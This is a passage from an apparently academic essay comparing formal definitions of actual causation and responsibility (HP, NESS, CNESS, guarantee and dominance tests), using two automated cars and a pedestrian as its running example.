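| failed | (keep on, hold) | **neither** | **A and B** | **the pair** | **A and B** |
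| failed | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A | A |

Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three HP versions, and Beckers proves the same for NESS and CNESS. If an investigator shows that the pedestrian would have been safe had B yielded, B's failure to yield is a cause under all of these definitions.

A finding that a move was *not* a cause is less secure. Halpern illustrates this with two companies that pollute a river, one dumping 100 kilograms and the other 60. If 120 kilograms are needed to kill the fish, both contributions are necessary, as in (swerve, hold) with working brakes. If 50 are needed, either contribution is enough, as in the overdetermined collision. If 80 are needed, the larger contribution is enough alone but the smaller is not, and the smaller polluter is in the same position as B in (keep on, hold) with working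 brakes.

In this last case, the 2015 definition makes only the larger polluter a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, because the smaller one's 60 kilograms would then have been decisive. Likewise, the older versions count B's holding as a cause even though A kept on, because A could have swerved and B's move would then have been decisive. Halpern notes that the smaller polluter would typically count in law as a contributing cause, but doubts that this should depend on what the other company might have done.

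The newer definitions do not remove the difficulty, because the verdict on B also depends on which variables represent A's move. So far $A$ has been one variable with three values. Suppose instead that one variable records whether A braked and another whether it steered towards B's lane. In (keep on, hold), A did neither. "A did not brake" and "B held" are now together sufficient for the collision, whether or not A steers, and neither is sufficient alone. B's holding is therefore now a NESS cause and, by the same reasoning, a CNESS cause. It is also now part of an HP cause, together with A's not steering.

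Splitting the variable lets the analyst hold fixed that A did not brake, which recreates the failed-brakes version. A single variable suits a planner that chooses between whole manoeuvres, while two variables suit a system that issues braking and steering commands independently. The but-for verdict is the same in both models because B's yielding alone would not have helped.

### Parts of causes and idle assassins

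If the pair is the cause on the HP definition, one could call each part a cause too and treat the disagreement with NESS as one of wording, but Beckers objects to this step. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on his definition. Beckers responds with a variant of one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, in which a prisoner dies if either a loader loads a gun and a shooter fires it, or a second gunman fires a different gun. The loader loads, the shooter does not fire, and the second gunman kills the prisoner. Everyone agrees that the loading was not a cause, because nobody fired that gun.

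Beckers then supposes that the second gunman fires only because the shooter does not. The loaded gun is still irrelevant, but under HP the loading is part of a cause. That cause is the pair "the loader loaded and the shooter did not fire". Reversing both would have saved the prisoner, because the shooter would have fired an empty gun and the second gunman would not have fired. Reversing only one would not have saved him. Loading is not a NESS or CNESS cause, because it could help to guarantee the death only if the shooter fired, and he did not.

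The example works because the shooter's restraint has opposite effects, since it makes the loaded gun harmless but also sets off the second gunman. Nothing similar happens on the street with failed brakes. Swerving there is never worse for the pedestrian than keeping on, and yielding is never worse than holding, so the model is what is called monotone. *AUDITA*, which uses the HP definition to grade the causes that survive a preliminary check, proves that its results match the NESS test in monotone models. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) had earlier given conditions under which a definition modelled on NESS is equivalent to an HP definition. The loader example is a reason not to treat parts as causes in general, but it doesn't rule out doing so for these two cars.

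Beckers discusses a second example in which the HP definition leaves out too much. A gang leader orders the gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once, each shot being enough to kill. Since the others would not have fired without the leader, the death depends on the leader alone. The followers are therefore not part of any HP cause, though they are causes under CNESS. Under the HP definition, B would likewise not be part of a cause if its software held its place only because A kept going.

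Plain NESS has a different problem. Beckers returns to the two assassins but makes the first one faster, so that if both shoot, the first bullet kills the victim, who falls out of the path of the second. If the first assassin does not shoot but the second does, the first bullet does not hit, so the second bullet hits and the victim dies. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the first assassin's not shooting is a NESS cause of the death, which Beckers calls absurd.

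CNESS excludes it. If the first assassin had shot, the shot would have caused the death through the first bullet's hitting, a variable already on the original path. The alternative would therefore also have caused the death, along a shorter version of the same path, so the second condition fails. The HP definition excludes it too.

A more detailed model of the street produces the same absurdity. Add a variable $Q$, which is 1 if B's car blocks an attempted swerve by A and 0 otherwise. With failed brakes the equations are

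$$Q = 1 \ \text{ if } A = \text{swerve and } B = \text{hold; otherwise } Q = 0,$$

$$H = 1 \ \text{ if } A = \text{keep on or } Q = 1; \text{ otherwise } H = 0.$$

The outcomes are the same as before. In (swerve, hold), A's swerve and B's holding are together sufficient for the blocking, but B's holding alone is not. The blocking is sufficient for the collision, so A's swerve is now a NESS cause, even though it was the only move by either car that could have helped the pedestrian. It is not a CNESS cause, because if A had kept on, that would have caused the collision directly. It is not an HP cause either. A realistic crash model will contain many intermediate variables like $Q$, which is a good reason to prefer CNESS or HP to plain NESS.

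### Whether B's holding did anything

$Q$ also undermines the verdict that both cars caused the overdetermined collision. In (keep on, hold), A never tried to swerve, so B blocked nothing and $Q$ is 0. B can affect the collision only through $Q$. B's holding is no longer sufficient by itself, because a sufficient condition must produce the collision under every combination of the other variables, including one in which A swerves and $Q$ is 0. B's move is therefore neither a NESS nor a CNESS cause. Under the HP definition, if $Q$ is fixed at 0 and A swerves, there is no collision. A's keeping on is then a cause by itself, so the pair of moves is no longer minimal and B's move is not even part of a cause.

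Halpern finds the same pattern in a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started alone. In the simplest model, the pair is the cause. If the model includes a variable for the match starting the fire without lightning, only the lightning is a cause. If it has separate variables for lightning alone, the match alone and both together, the lightning and the match are each a cause. Halpern considers this a merit of the definition, arguing that people add such variables when they care how the outcome came about.

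The HP definition can therefore identify the pair, each car separately or A alone as the cause, even though the outcome of each combination of moves does not change. B's operator has a reasonable case for the model with $Q$, since B was an obstacle on a route that A never took. A's operator can reply that the verdict relies on an impossible combination, in which A swerves and B is alongside but does not block it. Halpern accepts a similar objection to a railway example, which requires imagining that a train fails to take the track its switch was set for. He suggests disregarding possibilities less normal than what actually happened.

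More generally, it can be doubted whether an action that made no difference to the outcome can be a cause at all. Fischer (2021), in a doctoral thesis also called *Actual Causation*, argues that no single concept of causation covers every case and distinguishes three. An event is a *total* cause if preventing it would have been enough to prevent the effect. It is a *path-changing* cause if preventing it would have prevented the effect only if certain other consequences of preventing it were also blocked. The third kind is a *contributing* cause. In the simple model, neither car's move is a total cause, and changing either move has no side effects to block, so only contributing causation could apply.

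Fischer also argues that some causal claims guide interventions, while others indicate who is responsible for an outcome. An engineer looking for a single software change that would have saved the pedestrian will not find one in either car, and can correctly say that neither car's choice alone made the difference. But someone deciding whose conduct to examine would be wrong to stop there, because the same reasoning would clear both assassins.

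Other philosophers reply that the actions did make a difference, given the right starting point. Andreas and Günther's most recent definition starts from a situation that leaves open whether the supposed cause and the effect occur, then adds the cause and checks whether the effect follows. If both cars' moves are left open, adding that A keeps going guarantees the collision. Andreas and Günther call this factual difference-making and contrast it with asking what would have happened without the cause. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that their definition is equivalent to one that asks that counterfactual question, so the contrast does not hold.

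Their definition also requires certain facts that one leaves open to be "deviant", meaning that they depart from a default. To show that A's keeping on was a cause, one has to leave B's holding open, so holding has to count as more deviant than yielding. If keeping one's lane is the default and driving on towards a pedestrian is deviant, A's keeping on fails the test and B's holding passes it. B would then be the only cause, which is hard to believe because B stayed in its lane. As Beckers notes, a condition of this kind can also prevent a but-for cause from counting as a cause. So even the positive verdicts in the table hold only across definitions that leave out normality.

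No definition of causation has ended the dispute. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right and can only try to show that his is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples. People still use the existing definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), for example, adopts Halpern's 2015 version to explain outcomes such as a refused loan.

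### A version for the law

Andreas, Armgardt and Günther (2022), in *Counterfactuals for causal responsibility in legal contexts*, want a test that lawyers can apply without learning causal modelling. They object that the older HP definitions are too complicated for this purpose and that the 2015 version fails to identify individual causes, when the law must eventually assign responsibility to individuals. Their solution is to apply the but-for question twice. An event $c$ is a cause of $e$ if both occurred and there is a set $C$ of actual events, including $c$, such that:

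1. if none of the events in $C$ had occurred, $e$ would not have occurred;
2. in that situation, if any of them had occurred after all, $e$ would have occurred.

In the overdetermined collision, let $C$ contain A's keeping on and B's holding. If both moves are removed, the result is (swerve, yield), and the pedestrian is safe. If either one is then restored by itself, A hits the pedestrian. Each move is therefore a cause rather than just part of one.

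The second condition excludes irrelevant events. In the paper's main example, two arsonists set fire to a house while its owner sits in the backyard. Removing all three events would have saved the house, but so would removing only the two fires, so the owner's sitting in the backyard does not belong in the set.

The test extends to larger groups. In another example, nine of a company's eleven directors voted to keep selling a product that may be toxic. If four of the nine had voted the other way, sales would have stopped, but no fewer would have been enough. Each of the nine votes was a cause because it belonged to such a group of four.

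So far this gives the same verdicts on the collision as NESS and CNESS. The paper then makes a larger change by adding legal duties, partly to limit which omissions count. It considers "normatively ideal" worlds, in which everyone concerned fulfils their legal duties. An action is causally responsible for a harm only if it passes the iterated test and the agent does not perform it in any of these worlds. If Bob promised to water Ann's plant and let it die, his omission is causally responsible, because he waters the plant in all of these worlds. Queen Elizabeth's failure to water it is not, because she made no promise and doesn't water it in some of them.

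On this version, B is causally responsible for the collision only if it had a duty to open a gap. If it had no such duty, the fact that it held its position is still a cause, but the law can disregard it. The same applies to A, which might have had no duty to swerve towards an occupied lane. If neither car had a duty to act differently, neither is causally responsible.

The paper also gives a version for people rather than actions, which tests whether the harm would have happened if everyone in a group had fulfilled their duties and otherwise behaved as much as possible as they actually did. The two versions give different results if A had a duty to swerve and B had no duty to yield. On the version for actions, A's staying on course is causally responsible, because it breached A's duty and belongs to the set that also contains B's holding its place. On the version for people, nobody is responsible,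 because if both cars had done what the law required, A would have swerved, B would have held its place, and A would still have hit the pedestrian. The second result fits better with the usual reason for requiring causation as well as a breach, which is that the breach should have made a difference to the harm.

The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the iterated test also wrongly counts preempted factors as causes. These are factors that would have brought about the harm if something else had not done so first. This does not matter on the simple model, where B's holding is one of two sufficient factors. But if B's holding was only a block that A never encountered, counting B as a cause may be this same mistake.

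## Whether a car could have guaranteed safety whatever the other did

In the but-for test, a car could have prevented the collision if a different move would have kept the pedestrian safe, given what the other car actually did. In a stronger sense, a car could have prevented it only if it had a move that would have kept the pedestrian safe whatever the other car did. At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, A could have prevented the collision in both senses, because braking would have kept the pedestrian safe whatever B did. B could have prevented it only in the weaker sense, because yielding would have saved the pedestrian given that A swerved, but not if A had kept on.

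### From "could have done otherwise" to a guarantee

The stronger reading grew out of a debate about moral responsibility. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt criticized the "principle of alternate possibilities", which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have acted differently. As Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Frankfurt constructed cases in which the principle gives the wrong answer. The principle has nevertheless become a common starting point for formal work on responsibility in AI.

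Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turn the principle into a logic. They begin with a case from California, where a four-year-old accidentally shot a younger cousin and police arrested the victim's grandfather. On their account, the grandfather did not force the death but could have prevented it by locking the gun away. To handle several agents, they use the logician Marc Pauly's framework for describing what a group can bring about by combining its members' actions. A group is blameable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group could have acted together to prevent it, whatever everyone else did.

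For car A alone, in the profile $(a, b)$, this becomes the guarantee test:

$$H(a, b) = 1, \ \text{ and some } a' \text{ in } S_A \text{ gives } H(a', b') = 0 \ \text{ for every } b' \text{ in } S_B.$$

The but-for test requires $a'$ to be safe only against $b$, the move B actually made, whereas the guarantee test requires it to be safe against every move B could have made.

Frankfurt's principle, which the logic formalises, says that a person is morally responsible only if they could have acted differently. The logic's definition makes that ability sufficient as well as necessary, once the harm has happened. The word "blameable" is therefore too strong, because a car that meets the definition could have ensured safety but may have had a good reason not to.

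### The verdicts on the two cars

With working brakes, A passes the guarantee test in all three harmful profiles, because braking is safe whether B yields or holds. B never passes, because yielding fails if A keeps on, and holding fails if A swerves or keeps on. So at (swerve, hold), only A passes, although both cars are but-for causes.

If A's brakes have failed, neither car passes the test in any profile, because A's swerve fails if B holds and B's yielding fails if A keeps on. The pair passes as a group, since they could have guaranteed safety if A swerved and B yielded. With working brakes the pair also passes, but only because A does, and Naumov and Tao's logic makes any group blameable if some of its members are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) excludes unneeded members by counting only the smallest groups that could have prevented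 the outcome. On its definition, the responsible group is A alone when the brakes work and A with B when they have failed.

Under the Fairness axiom of the 2018 logic, a group that is blameable for an outcome once is blameable whenever that outcome occurs in the same game. An investigator who knows which moves were open to the cars therefore needs to establish only that A hit the pedestrian, not which move either car made. The but-for test lacks this property because its result for B changes with A's move.

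Any car that passes the guarantee test is also a but-for cause, because a move that is safe against everything the other car could do is safe against what it did. Baier and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups and for games with many moves. Switching to the guarantee test can therefore only remove cars from the list of but-for causes. At (swerve, hold), it removes B. With failed brakes, it removes B at (swerve, hold) and A at (keep on, yield), leaving no car on the list.

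### Nobody responsible, or too many

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* describes two ways a joint decision can fail to produce exactly one responsible party. A *responsibility gap* is a harmful outcome for which no single agent passes the guarantee test, and *diffusion of responsibility* is one for which two or more agents pass it.

The paper's example of a case with neither problem is the car and lorry at the yellow light, which is based on a crash involving one author's uncle. He braked to obey the light, and the lorry behind him struck his car and broke his neck. In the model, only the uncle could have avoided the crash, by driving on, so he alone is responsible. But he was injured while trying to obey the law, so this kind of verdict is a poor guide to fault.

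In the street scene with working brakes, A is again the only responsible party in every harmful profile. Responsibility becomes diffused if we remove A's option to keep on, so that it can only brake or swerve. The only harmful profile is then (swerve, hold), and B passes the test along with A, because B could have guaranteed safety by yielding. Both cars behave exactly as they did at (swerve, hold) in the original case, where B was not responsible only because A could have kept on, although it didn't.

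With failed brakes, all three harmful profiles leave a responsibility gap. The paper's example of clemency for a prisoner on death row has the same structure. In many US states, a board and the governor must both agree to clemency. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, since the other might have refused anyway. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) rejects this definition of responsibility as inadequate for group decisions because it so often leaves a gap.

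"Responsibility gap" also has an older use, for harm done by something that lacks moral agency, such as an animal or, on many accounts, an AI system. The gap in this collision has a different source, since two careful human drivers with the same options would also leave it.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, worked out what it takes to remove such gaps. They require a responsible agent for good outcomes as well as bad ones. When everyone can see the moves already made, this requirement is met exactly when every course the decision can take includes a point where some agent, called a dictator, can guarantee whichever outcome it chooses. If its brakes work, A is a dictator, because it can ensure safety by braking or a collision by keeping on. If its brakes have failed, either car can ensure a collision but neither can ensure safety. The paper's example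 of a decision without a dictator is the launch of American nuclear missiles. Two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time, so that neither can launch alone, just as neither car can save the pedestrian alone when A's brakes have failed.

A gap can also close if one agent makes several of the decisions. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with three factories that must each dump waste into one of two nearby lakes, where two loads in the same lake kill its fish. No factory can protect all the fish by itself, but a company that controls the last two factories to act can. A company that controls only the first two still leaves a gap. If one system chose the moves of both A and B, it could choose (swerve, yield) and would be responsible for any collision, even with failed brakes. Two cars that run copies of the same software but decide separately would not count as one agent in this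 sense.

The 2025 paper on sequential mechanisms treats diffusion of responsibility as a defect, and it can produce a "circle of blame" in which each party points to the other. Mohsen and Naumov see a benefit in it. If two agents can each guarantee safety, one can malfunction without causing harm, provided the other acts. They call this "peer oversight" and recommend it for systems of unreliable AI agents. An engineer might reasonably want it on the road, although it makes blame harder to assign after a crash in which both cars failed.

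### Forcing, allowing and contributing

The clemency board and the governor each did something that made the execution certain, which the guarantee test ignores. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define three kinds of causal responsibility that make room for this. An agent is responsible for an outcome

- *actively* if its own action made the outcome certain whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable from the start;
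- *passively* if the outcome occurred and the agent could have avoided it by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did;
- *contributively* if the agent belonged to a group whose actions made the outcome certain, and the actions of the rest of the group would not have done so.

Passive responsibility is the but-for test. Contributive responsibility is the NESS test applied to agents' choices, without the intermediate variables that caused trouble for B's holding. The guarantee test is a stronger form of passive responsibility. Here are the verdicts for single cars:

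| A's brakes | What happened | Active | Passive | Contributive | Guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | neither | A and B | A and B | A |
| work | (keep on, hold) | A | A | A | A |
| work | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A | A |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | B | B | B | neither |
| failed | (keep on, hold) | A and B | neither | A and B | neither |
| failed | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A | neither |

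In the first row, neither car forced the collision, because it took both cars' moves to cause it. With failed brakes, B staying in its lane is enough on its own to cause the collision, so B is actively responsible for it.

Only the contributive column has no gaps. Parker and colleagues prove that somebody contributes to every outcome that was not inevitable. In their example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man alone forced the fall or could have stopped it by letting go, but each belonged to a pair strong enough to push the car over.

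The active and guarantee columns each happen to cover the cases the other misses. When the brakes work, A could always have guaranteed safety, and when they have failed, at least one car always forced the harm. Mohsen and Naumov also consider a notion that combines the power to prevent an outcome with having made it certain. Under that notion, someone on this street would always be responsible, but the grounds would change. At (swerve, hold), A is responsible for an option it did not use if the brakes work, and B is responsible for what it did if they have failed.

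Measures built for traffic also have the gap shown in the passive column. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) starts with a score for how many of one road user's possible moves another takes away, compared with what would be available if that other road user stood still. In the paper's example, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same moves of a second pedestrian. Each scores zero because the second pedestrian would have gained no moves if only one of them had stood still. Two more moves would have been available if both had. The paper therefore scores groups as well. It then ranks the road users, placing one lower if it has no effect alone and only adds to a restriction that others impose without it.

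### When the guarantee costs lives

Braking costs A very little in the running case. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, describe two self-driving cars for which a guarantee is much more expensive. Four pedestrians are stranded in the middle of a busy four-lane highway, and the cars, *a* and *b*, are too close to stop. Each can pull left, go straight or pull right, where there is a bus. The table lists who dies:

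| | *b* left | *b* straight | *b* right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* left | the pedestrians | people in both cars | people in *b* and its bus |
| *a* straight | people in both cars | the pedestrians | people in *b* and its bus |
| *a* right | people in *a* and its bus | people in *a* and its bus | people in both cars and both buses |

Either car can guarantee the pedestrians' survival by pulling to the right and hitting a bus. So if the pedestrians die, both cars pass the guarantee test, and responsibility is diffuse. But hitting the bus is also certain to kill the car's own passengers and some of the people on the bus. It seems perverse to hold a car responsible for not doing this.

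One response is to define the harm more broadly. A factory could always protect the fish in one lake by endangering those in another, so Mohsen and Naumov count the death of fish in any lake as the harm. On the highway, however, every cell contains deaths. If the harm is that somebody dies, neither car could have prevented it, so neither is responsible.

Naumov and Yew instead assign each action a cost and limit the cost each agent will accept. They base one such limit on a 2016 remark by Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager, who said that if only one life is sure to be saved, "save the one in the car". They model this as a ban on any action certain to kill more of the car's own occupants than is unavoidable. If *a* follows this policy, it cannot pull right. It can still go left or straight, but neither guarantees the pedestrians' survival because *b* might make the same choice. So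 *a* no longer passes the test, while *b*, which does not follow the policy, still does.

If both cars follow the policy, neither passes. Together they could still save the pedestrians if one went left and the other went straight, but the cars would collide head-on. The policy permits this if it applies to each car separately, because neither move alone makes the collision certain. If it applied to their joint decision, it would forbid the collision and the pedestrians would die. Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant the policy to apply to each car separately.

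A manufacturer could thus clear its car of responsibility by programming it to value its own customers more, which is a strong reason not to let the manufacturer set the limits. Mercedes-Benz later withdrew the policy, saying that German law does not permit a decision for one person and against another. Naumov and Yew also model a German rule under which an automated car must always damage property to avoid killing a person. That rule would never excuse A for sacrificing the pedestrian to avoid damage to itself.

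Cost can also set the degree of blame. In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov (2019) call a group blameable to degree $s$ if it could have guaranteed prevention at a total cost of no more than $s$. Blame is weaker when the minimum cost of guaranteeing prevention is higher. Their main example is from Foshan, China, where 18 people walked past a two-year-old after a van ran her over in 2011. In a simplified version with three passers-by, helping costs each of them 1,000 yuan and the third arrives too late to save her, so only the first two are individually blameable.

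Cao and Naumov measure the absolute sacrifice, which is the whole cost of the preventive action. The alternative, relative sacrifice, is how much more prevention would have cost than what the agent actually did. Suppose hard braking costs A 4 units because it bruises the passengers, and swerving costs 3. At (swerve, hold), A's absolute sacrifice for a guarantee is 4 and its relative sacrifice is 1. Cao and Naumov consider the relative measure suitable when someone skimped on safety and a small extra expense would have prevented the harm. They prefer the absolute measure when a passer-by could have helped for 1,000 yuan but was about to spend that money on a wheelchair for an ill child, because the relative sacrifice would be zero. With failed brakes, only the two cars together can guarantee safety, and their costs are added together. If yielding costs B 1 unit, the pair's absolute sacrifice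 is 3 + 1 = 4, but no rule here determines how they should split it.

### Choosing without knowing the other car's move

The best argument for the guarantee test is that both cars commit at the same moment. The but-for test takes the other car's actual move as given, though neither car could observe the other's move. Baier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and the bad outcome is a mismatch. If the choices differ, each player is a but-for cause, because switching would have produced a match, yet neither had any reason to switch. Under the guarantee test, neither player is a cause, because neither could have guaranteed a match.

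B's operator could make the same argument about (swerve, hold), that B did not know A would swerve, but the argument is weaker here. Yielding is safe if A brakes or swerves, holding is safe only if A brakes, and neither is safe if A keeps going. No belief about A's move could therefore have made holding the better choice for the pedestrian.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's choices by when they avoid the harm. One choice *dominates* another if it avoids the harm in every case in which the other does. An agent is "inexcusably" passively responsible if a choice that dominates its actual one would have avoided the harm, given what else happened. Such an agent cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know what others would do.

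On the street, yielding dominates holding, braking dominates swerving, and swerving dominates keeping on. So whenever a car is a but-for cause, it had a dominating move that would have saved the pedestrian, and the inexcusable verdicts match the but-for verdicts in all six rows. In the coin game, neither heads nor tails dominates, so both players are excused. The dominance test therefore separates the two situations better than the guarantee test, which excuses both B and the coin players. It also gives a better answer when A's brakes have failed, A keeps on and B yields. A could not have guaranteed safety, but swerving was its only move with any chance of success, and B had opened the gap.

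A similar idea can guide the cars beforehand. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent picks an action that could not make it passively responsible, the harm does not occur unless it was inevitable. In the failed-brakes version, A could be passively responsible if it keeps on, since B might yield and swerving would then have prevented the collision. Swerving avoids this risk, because if B holds, keeping on would not have prevented the collision either. Likewise, B could be passively responsible if it holds, since A might swerve, but not if it yields. If both follow the rule, A swerves and B yields, which is the only safe combination. They reach it without communicating, even though neither can guarantee it alone. In the coin game, every choice could make the player passively responsible, so the rule cannot help.

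Dominance is therefore a better standard than a guarantee for judging a choice that one car made without knowing the other's. A's greater power may still justify giving it a larger share of the responsibility at (swerve, hold), but that does not require clearing B. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives a larger share to the car in the snow that could have avoided its collision entirely.

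A weakness of the dominance argument is that it counts only the harm in the table. If a lorry were following B closely, slowing down might save the pedestrian when A swerved, but needlessly injure B's passengers when A braked. If those injuries count, yielding no longer dominates holding, and B's ignorance of A's move could excuse holding.

Either test also depends on which of A's moves B had to allow for. B had more power to prevent the collision if it was entitled to rule some of them out. De Giacomo and colleagues check an agent's choices only against behaviour that fits a stated specification of its surroundings. If the specification for B excluded cars that keep driving at pedestrians, the comparison would leave out the case where A keeps going. B could then guarantee safety by yielding, so it would pass even the guarantee test at (swerve, hold).

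## When one car reacts to the other or loses its chance first

In the case described so far, both cars commit at the same moment and neither can respond to the other. On a real street, automated cars track each other and keep revising their plans, so if B had moved differently, A might have done so too. One car may also lose its chance to save the pedestrian while the other can still act.

### A car that waits for a gap

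Suppose B moves and A responds. A's policy, the rule by which it chooses a move from what it observes, is to swerve if B yields and otherwise to keep on. B holds its place, A keeps on, and A hits the pedestrian. The equation for $A$ is now

$$A = \text{swerve} \ \text{ if } B = \text{yield; otherwise } A = \text{keep on}.$$

Whether the pedestrian would have been safe if B had yielded depends on how the counterfactual treats A. If A's action stays fixed, the action profile becomes (keep on, yield), and A still hits the pedestrian. If A's policy keeps running, A detects the gap and swerves, and the pedestrian is safe.

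To test A's own move, the analyst overrides the policy and leaves B at hold, since B has already moved. Braking would have saved the pedestrian, but swerving would not. These are the but-for causes of the collision at (keep on, hold):

| A's brakes | A's action frozen | A's policy left running |
|---|---|---|
| work | A | A and B |
| failed | neither | B |

The but-for test as stated earlier held the other car's move fixed. That caused no problem when neither car reacted to the other. When one car does react, the test should instead hold its policy fixed, since intervening on the other car's move does not change that policy.

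An example from Kerkhove and colleagues shows why a but-for test should let one system's response change when its input changes. A car has a distracted human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals. The car approaches an obstacle, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the car hits nothing. Without the signal, the assistant would have driven on, so the signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. But if the test removes the signal while holding the assistant's braking fixed, the outcome stays the same, and the signal no longer counts as a but-for cause. Under that version of the test, a sensor could never be a but-for cause of anything it affects only through the system that reads it.

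Kerkhove and colleagues also prove that, in general, a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided it, provided everyone else responded according to their equations. This condition is weaker than the guarantee test because B's yielding has to prevent the collision only under A's actual policy, not against moves that A's software would never have made.

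Their corresponding result for the HP definition is harder to use because the analyst must know beforehand which variables to freeze. Their method also excludes loops. If A and B watch each other, each equation contains the other car's move, so neither can be solved first. They suggest adding time to the model, so that B's move at one instant could depend on what A did an instant earlier.

Leaving A's policy running makes B's causal status depend on a part of A's program that never ran. If A's software would have ignored the gap and kept going, B was not a but-for cause. A log of A's actual driving would not show whether the software would have done so.

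### Whether A is still a cause

If A's brakes work, both moves are but-for causes, so both are causes under the HP definition and CNESS. If the brakes have failed, the two definitions give different results for A. Under HP, B's holding is a cause by itself, so the pair of moves is no longer minimal and A's keeping on is not even part of a cause. Under CNESS, A's keeping on is still a cause, because it was sufficient for the collision and swerving would not have contributed to a collision. B is like the gang leader in Beckers's example, and A is like a follower who fires on the leader's order.

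The disagreement disappears if the model includes the variable $Q$, which is 1 only if B blocks an attempted swerve. A never tried to swerve, so $Q$ was 0. With $Q$ fixed at 0, a swerve would have saved the pedestrian, so A's keeping on becomes an HP cause alongside B's holding. CNESS gives the same two causes. In the case where A did not react to B, adding $Q$ meant that B's holding was no longer a cause, because B could affect the collision only by blocking A. Here B's holding remains a cause because it also affects the collision through A's decision.

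A's operator can object, as before, that freezing $Q$ requires imagining that A swerves into an occupied lane and nothing blocks it. A finding against A would also not mean that its software could have done better. With no brakes and B alongside, no policy could have saved the pedestrian, and A's policy was already to take the gap if one appeared.

### When freezing gives the wrong answer

The HP definition allows the analyst to hold another agent's action fixed even if that agent would have reacted. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) objects to the results. In its example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin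 poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Under the HP definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death because, if the poison stays in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues think it is wrong to call the bodyguard's choice a cause, since the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

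Their own definition attaches to each action an information state, which records what the agent relied on when it acted. It starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome while all other policies kept running. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the counterfactual. If the information would have been different, the action is only a contingency, a background condition under which the others count as the cause. The assassin's action forms such a set alone, so the bodyguard's action is not part of the cause.

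For the car that waits for a gap, this definition agrees with the but-for test. Under both, A and B are causes if the brakes work, and only B is a cause if they have failed. Adding $Q$ does not change this result, because the definition allows only actions as contingencies.

A harder case for the definition is a badly designed A that does the reverse, swerving if B holds and keeping on if B yields. The cars end up at (swerve, hold). Had B yielded, A would have kept on and hit the pedestrian anyway, so B had no more control than the bodyguard. The HP definition still counts B as a cause, because it allows A's swerve to be kept fixed when B's action is changed. If A's brakes work, Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition does not, because A could have prevented the collision on its own by braking.

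If the brakes fail, though, B also counts as a cause under the definition. Neither car could then have prevented the collision alone, so the smallest set of actions that would have prevented it includes both B yielding and A swerving regardless of what B did. Because A would have been acting on different information, its swerve counts as a contingency and B's not yielding counts as the cause. Yet B had no more control than when the brakes worked. The definition clears an agent like the bodyguard only if someone else could have prevented the harm alone, so it doesn't fully answer the objection that motivated it.

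The underlying problem also arises outside invented poisoning cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the card game Goofspiel, with agents taking 12 actions in total. In most games, the causes under the HP definition included at least two actions that agents had taken based on information that would have been different in the counterfactual, and those under the but-for test included at least three.

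### The last moment for each car

Timing can distinguish the cars even if neither reacts to the other, because one may lose its chance to prevent the collision first. Suppose both are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. A's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 7 m/s². B can slow at 3 m/s², and has to drop back 8 metres before A can move over. All times count back from the moment A would hit the pedestrian if it neither braked nor moved over.

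To stop, A needs

$$13.9 \times 0.2 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 2.8 + 13.8 = 16.6 \text{ metres}.$$

It covers this distance in 1.2 seconds at its present speed, so its last moment to brake is 1.2 seconds before impact. Meanwhile, B drops back by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds. Setting this equal to 8 gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8}{3}} \approx 2.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

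B must therefore begin to slow at least 2.3 seconds before impact. The deadline would be earlier if the calculation included any delay in B's brakes or the time A needs to steer across.

| Time before impact | If A's brakes work | If they have failed |
|---|---|---|
| more than 2.3 s | A can brake, or B can yield and A swerve | only both cars together can prevent the collision |
| 2.3 s to 1.2 s | only A can prevent it | too late |
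| less than 1.2 s | too late | too late |

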